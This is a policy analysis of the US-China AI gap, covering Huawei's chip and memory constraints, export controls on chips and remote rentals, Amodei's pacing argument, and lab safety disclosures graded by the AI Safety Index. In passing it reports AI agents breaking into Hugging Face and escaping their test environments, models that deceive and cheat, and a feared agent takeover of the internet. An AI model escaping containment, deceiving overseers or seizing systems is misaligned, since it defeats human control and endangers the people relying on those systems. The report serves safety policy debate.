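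The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei can make by adding up how many each source of memory could support. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. Another 430,000 rely on a stockpile of Samsung memory and on HBM smuggled in 2025. Chinese-made HBM supports only 240,000, and other smuggled HBM about 80,000. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many chips Huawei expects to ship, which gives the estimate some support.

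Epoch AI assumes the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, has started producing HBM3, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of it is usable.

Huawei also lacks access to chip manufacturing as good as Nvidia's. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC. A larger share of SMIC's chips may also be faulty. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that 26% of SMIC's advanced chips work, against 90% at TSMC.

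Huawei compensates for its weak chips by joining many of them into one large system, and Epoch AI thinks it competes best there. Price also helps, because if an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, they offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write its answers. Huawei's chips may therefore be a tolerable substitute for running models but a poor one for training them.

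Software also makes it harder to train models on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for these chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. The Chinese company Meituan, however, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If Meituan is right, domestic chips can train a large model, though perhaps at a higher cost than Nvidia's.

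ServerNews reports that Huawei has also moved up the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027. The earlier launch helps only if Huawei has enough memory for the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### What fewer chips limit

A shortage of chips hampers large training runs most, because they need tens of thousands of chips at once. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, company statements and the chips' efficiency that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

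Many Chinese labs have therefore trained abroad. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the release may now slip to early 2027 or later.

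The chip shortage also limits experiments, though this loss is less visible. Before a big run, researchers try many small changes to a model's design and data, and most of these fail. A lab that can run only 20 trials will miss ideas that a lab running 200 would find. Qian adds that this limit makes Chinese labs less attractive to researchers working in the United States, as do salaries about an eighth of the American level.

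Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, also uses many chips. To learn from one programming problem, the model may try it dozens of times, and each attempt uses as much computing as answering a user. Tasks that take an agent hours need far more. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that pre-training will fall to 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, so a Chinese lab might keep up on pre-training and still fall behind on agents.

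Labs also need the same chips to serve customers. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow. The conglomerates have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, however, are unprofitable and need a steady supply of new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times.

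Cheap electricity makes up for some of this, because a lab with plenty of power can run more of the less efficient chips. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and American data centres could be short of 49 gigawatts by 2028. But Heffernan also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, which suggests that China has far more buildings and power than it has chips to use them. A severe American power shortage could still narrow the gap by holding back American labs.

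Talent and data do even less to close the gap. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so labs in both countries pre-train on much the same material. Specialised data for post-training is scarcer in China, where the industry that produces it is still young. More efficient methods have helped more than either talent or data, and DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of its American rivals' computing power.

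### How many months behind

The broadest measure of the lag uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score by estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

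Since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. This is useful evidence about China because Chinese labs make many of the strongest open models, but it leaves out the models that Chinese labs keep closed.

The lag in months and the gap in points don't quite match. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the frontier moves in jumps, which can make a lag in months understate the gap. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and the next one scores 158 in August. An open model that scores 151 in December counts as four months behind, because no closed model had passed 150 before August. Yet it is 7 points behind,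 which is six months of progress at 14 points a year.

Results may also differ by type of task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It sensibly warned against generalising from this, since a lab can train hard on programming, which is useful for hacking, and neglect biology. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment also put Kimi K3 well below the newest American models in cyber ability.

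Expressing score gaps as percentages makes the American lead look smaller. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in July 2026, a record low, compared with 10% to 15% over the year before. Heffernan cites a gap of only 2.7% in March on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point lead on this type of scale means people would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Also, most people can't tell from an ordinary chat which of two models is better at finding a flaw in a bank's software.

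Experts differ partly because they are thinking of different gaps among these. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the American lead "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may have very good models they haven't shown anyone. American labs also hold models back, and in June officials were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The lag between the labs' private models could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one. This private lag matters more than the public one for accidents inside a lab,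 but less for misuse by outsiders.

By IFP's rough estimate, a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and distillation lets Chinese labs recover about half of it, Heffernan reports. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months if all four count equally. At that rate, losing a quarter of their training compute would set Chinese labs back by only about six weeks, before accounting for distillation. But Moonshot and Alibaba could fall much further behind than the national average because they depend more than other Chinese labs on overseas data centres.

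Anthropic also says a lack of compute is holding Chinese labs back, though it competes with them and wants tighter chip controls. Forecasts for 2027 vary widely. Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Z.ai's chief, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Since then, the United States has restricted compute rentals abroad. The analysts Lin cites expect the lag to grow in the near term, though Huawei's systems may fill part of the gap during 2027.

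### Whether a weaker model is less dangerous

Critics of American labs assume that less capable models are less dangerous, which is partly true for the most serious harms. American labs have built every frontier model since 2023, so the ability to help design a pathogen would probably appear in one of their systems first. A shortage of chips also limits how many agents a Chinese lab can run at once, which limits how large an accident inside the lab could become.

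Eric Xu's remark that Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to encounter such risks is consistent with this gap. But his company, Huawei, sells the chips that Chinese labs would need to develop AI faster, so he has a commercial interest in his advice. Some Chinese developers have already encountered such risks. Thorbecke cites a recent paper, co-written by DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, that describes the behaviour of agents as "untrustworthy".

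The main problem with the premise is that a short lag only delays a dangerous ability. Imagine that an American lab finds in January that its closed model can break into a common type of hospital software, and an open Chinese model gains the same ability in July. If hospitals have patched the software by June, the Chinese model arrives too late to do much damage, but if they take until the following January, attackers have six months to exploit the flaw.

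A lead therefore protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare defenses. Keeping the strongest American models from the public reduces misuse now, but it can also waste that time. A security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see which attacks are coming, and he worries that restricted access will leave defenders less prepared when Chinese models catch up. Early warning can give developers time to fix software, but six months may be too little to develop a vaccine against a biological weapon, let alone distribute one.

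Attackers also need only a model that is good enough for the job and won't refuse to help. For someone writing fraudulent emails, a weaker model that never refuses is more useful than a stronger one whose developer may close his account. Not all serious hacking requires a frontier model either. Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the software flaws that models such as Mythos find, without using those models. If a model's weights are public, a chip shortage in China doesn't limit attackers, because they can run the model on computers outside China.

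## Whether chip export controls reduce the danger

Chinese labs are short of advanced chips partly because American export controls keep the best ones from them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which chips Chinese companies may buy, and since November 2026 it has also restricted how much computing power they may rent abroad. Supporters expect the controls to improve safety in two ways. Labs with fewer chips build weaker models and run fewer agents, so accidents and attacks by users do less damage. The controls also lengthen the American lead, which could let American labs slow down and work on safety without Chinese labs overtaking them.

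A longer lead could bring the larger benefit, but only if the American labs actually slow down.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China. The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions that exchanged data more slowly.

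In October 2023, the Commerce Department closed that gap by judging chips mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's speed but faster memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them.

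The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, which Nvidia said would cost it $5.5 billion, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025, it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25% cut for the government. The Commerce Department changed its licence policy in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case.

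By May 2026, the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by then because Beijing was blocking the purchases, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Beijing did more than Washington to keep these chips from Chinese labs. If each were about as fast as an H100, the approved chips would have added almost a fifth to the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates is available to China.

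### Rented chips

Until recently, the controls covered the shipment of chips but not their use. A Chinese lab could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre as long as someone else owned the chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were trying to rent more of this capacity in November because they expected Washington to restrict it.

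The restriction took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this threshold equals about 750 H100s, which is less than 1% of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site.

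National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre in Singapore that starts renting a large cluster to Alibaba next year will need permission, even if it bought the chips before the rule existed. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule does not apply to the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run.

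The measure does not ban the business outright, as the law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But it makes evasion through a middleman harder because it covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the Commerce Department will presume that the chip supplier knew of a forbidden use.

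The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. The company could use those chips to answer users' questions, but they would be of little use for a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule will probably slow the training of new models more than it limits the use of existing ones.

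The same rule requires licences for shipments to five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that receive chips there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced. The repeal removes an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

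### The three bills

Congress may soon go further. In late October, newspapers reported that American officials suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spying for China. Beijing denies this. The reports gave new momentum to chip bills that had been in Congress for months.

By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and the White House could still press for changes, but Congress has passed some version of it every year for half a century.

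The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-generation chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing three days before Eastland, described an updated text that would make the ban permanent. The act also contains provisions against remote access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences before the Commerce Department granted them.

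Donald Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly turn his current policy into law. It could still matter a good deal because he has often changed his mind about the H20 and H200. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard says the act could make it harder for later administrations to loosen the rules.

To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

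The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron sell these machines to China. The administration would then have to impose its own controls on those companies. An earlier version banned their staff from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current version would only require them to get American permission. Of the three acts, this one could matter most to Huawei in the long run, because Huawei's chips depend on Chinese factories that use foreign tools.

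A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. The November rule controls the chips in a data centre, whereas this bill would let the Commerce Department control their rental.

### Smuggling and tracking

Smugglers have already brought large numbers of restricted chips into China, and American officials have been slow to act on suspicions. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, over possible smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the scandal became public.

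Tracking could make this kind of diversion easier to spot. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves less, because a bad connection can also cause a delay.

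Nvidia and other companies used to say that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. But tracking can't replace checks on customers, because a chip that stays in Malaysia will pass every location check even if a lab in Beijing is using it remotely.

### Why a longer lead might make AI safer

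The best-known safety argument for keeping Chinese labs behind comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published in September. He wants the labs to improve their models more slowly, a policy he calls pacing, which does not mean that they stop training. Together with his company's case for export controls, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems now help to build the next generation of AI, so their abilities could outgrow anyone's capacity to understand and control them.
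2. Safety researchers could make good use of extra time, because today's models already deceive, cheat and carry out attacks that researchers can study.
3. Labs in democratic countries can slow down together, but only by as much as their lead.
4. A longer lead therefore allows a longer slowdown, so democracies should keep it "as large as possible".
5. Governments can lengthen the lead by limiting China's access to chips.

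Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too primitive to teach researchers much about misbehaviour. He changed his mind about a slowdown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

The last step of the argument predates the essay. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were more important because DeepSeek had come close to American models at a lower cost. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

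An example with invented speeds shows how long a lead could last if American labs slowed down. Suppose they are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 6 / 0.5 = 12 months. If Chinese labs learn so much from American models that the American slowdown also slows them, to three-quarters speed, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and lasts 24 months.

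| | US speed | Chinese speed | Months until the lead is gone | US progress in that time, in months at full speed | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month lead | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6-month lead, China slows too | 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 9-month lead | 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

If American labs slow down, the extra time for safety research is the difference between how long their progress takes and how long it would have taken at full speed. As long as China doesn't slow down, the extra time gained before it catches up equals the original lead. If the Americans stopped completely, a six-month lead would last six months, all of it extra time. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 24 months, but the Americans would make 18 months' worth of progress in that time, so safety researchers would still gain six months.

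Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If American labs led by six months, they would gain only that much extra time unless Chinese labs slowed down as well.

Export controls would have to reduce Chinese computing power sharply to make up the difference. Before counting distillation, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds roughly three months of lead, so adding six months would mean cutting Chinese computing power to a quarter of its present level. Ending all Chinese rentals of computing power abroad would add only about six weeks.

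### Whether China would slow down too

The row in which China slows down is therefore important, and some evidence supports it. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation makes up for about half of China's chip disadvantage, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese labs gain from American progress in other ways too. A lab that trails by a few months can use methods that others have already shown to work, and buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the first customer paid.

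The article also adds two months to the usual figure for the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months. That would make the lead about nine months, as in the table's last row.

The effect of a slowdown would depend on its form. If the government limited the computing power that labs use for research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose much of their lead but probably not all of it. An extra six months of testing before each release might leave the real gap about the same. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its labs without first getting China's agreement.

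These estimates are uncertain because nobody has seen what Chinese labs do when American progress slows. If they could keep copying existing models for a while, the lead would at first shrink faster than the table shows.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is a ninefold lead in computing power, and that the number of months by which American models are ahead is the wrong thing to protect. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. If both had equally capable models, the American lab might do research 1.9 times as fast. It could then match the Chinese lab's pace with about 29% of its own chips and use the rest for safety work or to serve customers.

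On this view, American labs could use up their whole lead without falling behind, as long as they kept their advantage in chips. The paper considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its labs' chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or the export controls might stop working. Parrack also thinks poor security could eliminate any lead overnight by letting a spy steal a model's weights, but he expects pacing to give labs time to improve their security.

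### Whether American labs would spend the lead on safety

A longer American lead reduces the danger only if labs use some of it to make their models safer. Since 2023, American labs have at times been more than a year ahead of China, but they kept racing each other. Amodei could reply that the models were not yet dangerous enough to justify slowing down. He may be right, but he would still have no past example of labs choosing to use a lead for safety.

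Recent events are slightly more encouraging. After its agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models and cancelled a release. Parrack estimates that setbacks like these delayed the company by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might have been no slower overall. But OpenAI paused in response to a failure, and pacing is meant to slow development before one happens.

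Anthropic has committed to one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The evaluators could check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but neither company has to make one. Amodei also wants labs in democratic countries to agree to limit their speed, though he admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

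Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the United States can't afford to lose its lead. He and Amodei can therefore support the same chip ban for opposite reasons. If Trump's view prevails, the controls will still hold back Chinese labs but won't reduce the risk from American ones.

Qian doubts that any lead would be long enough to change this. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody could give a clear answer.

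Qian thinks the reason is largely psychological. People who worry about losing the race seize on any sign of Chinese strength, and they often mistake a government plan for an achievement, or one successful company for a whole industry. As long as this anxiety lasts, she argues, people can use "get ahead first" to oppose any limit on speed.

If, as Amodei argues, every extra month of lead allows another month for safety, a longer lead is always better, and there is no natural point at which to stop extending it and start using it. A government could solve this by setting a threshold in advance, for instance by requiring longer testing whenever the independently measured lead exceeds six months. Neither Trump nor the sponsors of the chip bills have proposed such a rule, and opponents would probably dispute the measurements.

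Amodei warns of grave danger if China gets ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter.

### How China responds to the controls

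Critics also say the controls encourage China to build its own chips, which would eventually reduce American influence. But Beijing blocked the H200 after Washington had approved it, so it evidently wants domestic chips even when American ones are available. Huawei also makes too few chips to replace more than part of the supply that the controls cut off, at least for the next few years.

A shortage may also push Chinese labs to use their chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek has done. ChinaTalk doubts that this cancels out the effect of the controls, because labs with more chips can try more ideas. When a Chinese lab publishes a clever method, American labs can use it too, on many more chips.

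The effect on rented computing power is less clear. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia knows how many chips a Chinese customer uses, and the American government can ask the operator for records or cut off its supply of chips. The government has no such power over a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. If the November rule drives training from Malaysia to China, Chinese labs will have less computing power, but outsiders will know less about how they use it.

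The rule also does little to reward careful labs. It applies based on where a company or its parent is headquartered, and the customer checks that the law firms describe are mainly about ownership. Tencent, which recently published a detailed safety report, faces the same limit as a Chinese company that does no testing. The Commerce Department could encourage outside testing by offering licences to labs that let independent evaluators test their models, but this would also help those labs build more capable models.

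Labs with fewer chips may also cut back on safety work. Suppose a lab uses five of its 100 chips for safety and then loses 25 chips. It could keep five on safety and cut its other work from 95 chips to 70, but whether it does depends on its priorities and how badly it needs a new product.

The recent steps by Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot show that a lab can do more for safety despite the chip shortage. But ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out. A lab that is behind and short of money has good reason to hurry, and controls that put it further behind could make it hurry more. Nobody has measured this effect, so it is hard to say whether it outweighs the benefit of weaker models.

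The most lasting harm from export controls may be distrust. Alberto reports that after Amodei's essay, the Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead makes the charge easier to believe, though a state newspaper would probably have objected anyway. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States came close to an overwhelming advantage. It might take more risks to catch up, in which case the controls would increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

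### Who gains from the controls

Companies that argue about the controls have money at stake. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In July 2026, Nvidia warned that the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business".

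Nvidia has recently sounded more open to export limits, now that it has less to lose because its sales to Chinese data centres are close to zero. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the Match Act could cost ASML more than the chip ban costs Nvidia.

American labs have the opposite interest, because chip controls weaken their Chinese competitors, leave more chips for customers at home, and cost the labs almost nothing. Anthropic credits the controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down.

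A limit on speed would also hold back Anthropic, which suggests that self-interest isn't Dario Amodei's only motive. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company encourages others to race by racing itself, even as it tries to set an example on safety. Anthropic's support for export controls and Nvidia's opposition to them are therefore both weak evidence about whether the controls improve safety. A lab's support for a binding limit on its own models would be better evidence of what it believes, because the lab would be giving something up.

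### An agreement with China

If both countries slowed down together, neither would need a lead to do so safely. In the illustration above, labs that all moved at half speed would keep the six-month gap indefinitely. The last part of Amodei's plan is cooperation with authoritarian governments, but he expects their compliance to be hard to check.

So far the two governments have agreed only to talk, not to limit what labs may build. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

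Before the summit, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) predicted that it would disappoint lab leaders who wanted a coordinated slowdown. They argued that agreements with China need verification rather than trust. Verifying a limit on training would require knowing where the large clusters are and what they are being used for. Inspectors could use some of the tools that the Chip Security Act would require, but smuggled chips and Huawei's own chips would be harder to find.

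Export controls could help bring about such an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. Beijing might not be interested, since it has already turned down the H200. Access to overseas computing power would probably be a better offer, because Moonshot and other labs depend on it. But if the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, a president might need Congress's approval to make that offer.

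## What the labs test and publish before release

Neither government inspects the other country's labs, so outsiders judge how careful a lab is mostly by what it publishes. The leading American labs publish far more than the Chinese ones. But a long report is better evidence of openness than of safety, because the developer usually chooses its own tests, runs most of them and writes up the results.

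### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out in advance what it will do if one of its models becomes dangerous. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share a structure:

1. The developer names abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing AI research without people.
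2. It tests new models to see whether they are approaching those levels.
3. If one is, the developer guards the weights more closely against theft and adds safeguards to the version it releases.

The tests in the second step are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and the developer reports them in the model's system card. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, describes many of them. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could give useful help with known biological and chemical weapons. It also tested versions without the usual refusal training, because refusals hide what a model can do.

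The experts found that the model was good at combining published research but weak on anything new, and that it overstated how likely its steps were to work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 needed strong protections but had not reached the level at which it could help create novel weapons.

In one test, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with human experts using three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures. A score of 36.4% matches an expert who outperforms 80% of their peers. OpenAI rated the model's biological ability High, one level below Critical. Meta rated its Muse Spark model high-risk in biology and chemistry without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, so its case for releasing the model depended on the safeguards working.

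Readers can question this evidence, for example by arguing that eleven experts are too few or that Meta trusts its safeguards too much. They can't assess DeepSeek's V4 in the same way, because the institute's researchers found no published tests of its biological or hacking risks.

Z.ai published a hacking score for GLM-5, which scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models look for flaws in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk of Opus 4.7, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk. Z.ai reported no hacking scores for a later version, GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested that version and found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026.

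### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six domains and evidence up to 3 June. Staff collected company documents, press reports, test results and survey answers. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies. The experts decided how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores on the American grade scale, where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 a C and 0 an F.

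| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
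| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 on the index and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. Anthropic and xAI are two grades apart, so the index supports the claim that labs within a country can differ more than the countries do, but only for the United States. The best and worst Chinese scores are 0.41 apart. xAI also scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

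The countries differ most clearly on risk assessment, which covers the testing of current models. All three Chinese companies failed, while even xAI got a D-. On current harms, however, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. That domain looks more at how products behave than at documents, using safety benchmarks and a company's record of incidents. The reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its Grok chatbot produced large numbers of sexual images of children, and one cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. The reviewers warned, though, that passing the benchmarks shows little more than "basic functionality".

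The existential safety grade covers how a company would control systems at least as capable as people. No company got above a D+, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers found no explicit strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored higher only because they have done more research and supported outside researchers.

Some of the indicators favour Western companies. Those for information sharing give companies credit for taking part in a G7 reporting scheme, although China isn't in the G7, for signing a European Union code of practice, and for answering the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, in xAI's case for the first time since the index began.

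The institute tried to correct for national differences by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. It explained that American companies tend to write their own policies, while Chinese companies often follow government standards, sometimes even in draft form. The reviewers still described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

The index also relies mostly on public information. The institute couldn't verify the companies' claims or assess how well they protect their model weights from theft. The index's evidence ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before several Chinese labs took their recent safety steps. It doesn't cover Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance.

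The trend up to June was poor. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reported promising steps by the companies behind the top three and suggested they might narrow the gap by the next edition. Of those five companies, only Meta then improved its grade. Alibaba's grade stayed the same, and the grades of Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI fell. OpenAI, which was already in the top three, also received a lower grade.

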